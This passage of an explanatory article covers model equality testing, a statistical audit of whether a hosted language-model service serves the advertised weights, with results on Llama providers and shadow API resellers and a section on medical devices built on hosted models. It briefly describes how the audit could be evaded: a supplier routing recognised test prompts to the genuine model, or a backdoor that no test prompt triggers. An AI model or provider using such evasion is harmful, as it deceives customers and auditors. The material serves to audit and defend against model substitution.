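For example, suppose the prompt is "The sky is" and each answer is one word. The reference gives "blue" three times and "grey" once, while the service gives "grey" three times and "blue" once. Three of the six pairs within each set match, so $\bar{k}_{PP}$ and $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ are both 0.5. Of the 16 pairs with one answer from each set, six match, so $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is 0.375. The distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.25.

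To see whether chance could explain this, the customer pools the eight answers and divides them into two groups of four. Of the 70 possible divisions, 34 give a distance of at least 0.25. Chance would therefore produce such a result about 49% of the time, so the test finds no good evidence of a difference. With 12 answers from each source in the same proportions, the figure falls to about 4%, below the usual threshold of 5%. Real tests use many prompts and longer answers.

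### What the test found

Gao and colleagues first tested models that they had changed themselves. They had quantised some and added a *watermark* to others, a hidden pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for these changes. It was much less sensitive to fp16, a common format that stores weights in 16 bits instead of 32.

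It also detected small amounts of fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the researchers fine-tuned a model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. A customer may therefore notice an update without knowing which tasks the supplier intended it for.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that offered versions of Meta's Llama models. Eleven matched neither the 32-bit nor the 16-bit form of the published weights. Each test cost less than $1, so a customer could afford to repeat it regularly.

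All the Perplexity services tested failed. One differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Its answers were unusually repetitive, and three continuations of one passage all gave the same invented publisher and year. Different settings for choosing words could cause this repetition even with the correct weights, so the result doesn't show that Perplexity had substituted another model.

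A failed test also doesn't show that a service is worse. On a coding benchmark, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in accuracy between two services. A customer who finds a difference still has to check whether it affects their work.

One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this in the paper and state that the companies didn't see the results before publication. They also released their code and data, so others can check the analysis.

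### Repeated tests and suppliers that cheat

A customer who runs the test every week with a 5% threshold should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. A stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but makes real changes easier to miss. Repeating the test after an alarm helps, because a real change will usually still be there, while a chance result probably won't happen again.

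Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The test covers only the prompts the customer chose, so it would miss a backdoor that none of them triggers. A dishonest supplier could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Customers can make this harder by using prompts that resemble their normal requests.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow" services, unofficial suppliers that claim to provide access to well-known models and have a reason to deceive. It checked three of them using model equality testing and LLMmap, a tool that identifies models from their answers, and the two methods broadly agreed. At one supplier, for example, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from those of the official versions. The paper warns that a pass doesn't certify that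 a supplier is providing the right model.

Gao and colleagues mention a method by Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) that also works on language models but doesn't guarantee how often an audit will be correct. A supplier could instead prove cryptographically that it ran a particular model, but in one earlier study, producing the proof for a single prediction by a small image network took 41 minutes. Such proofs and the chip-signed statements described earlier both need the supplier's cooperation, whereas an equality test needs only the model's answers.

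When a model's weights are secret, a customer can detect a change by comparing the model's current answers with answers collected before the change. This comparison cannot show that the earlier version was the one the supplier advertised.

### Medical devices built on hosted models

A medical device can now change in both ways. A manufacturer might build a device that talks to patients using another company's language model. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that this company may update its model after the device is on sale. Even a manufacturer with a detailed plan for its own changes may therefore not control the most important change.

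In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that editing the prompts, safety filters or user interface can change such a device, as can changing the model. Manufacturers may also know little about how another company trained the model they use, which makes it hard to find the cause of an error.

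FDA's paper suggests that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA's paper also discusses a file that someone could submit to FDA with information about the underlying model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting this file wouldn't authorise the model for use in any device, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its device is safe and effective. These ideas are for discussion and don't create new requirements.

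With equality testing, the manufacturer could save the model's answers when FDA approves the device, compare new answers with them every week, and repeat its medical tests whenever it finds a difference. If each weekly test detects a particular change 77% of the time, and the results are independent, two tests will detect it about 95% of the time. But patients would be using the changed device in the meantime. A contract that keeps the old model available until the manufacturer has tested the new one would prevent this, and the weekly comparison could help check that the supplier is keeping to it.
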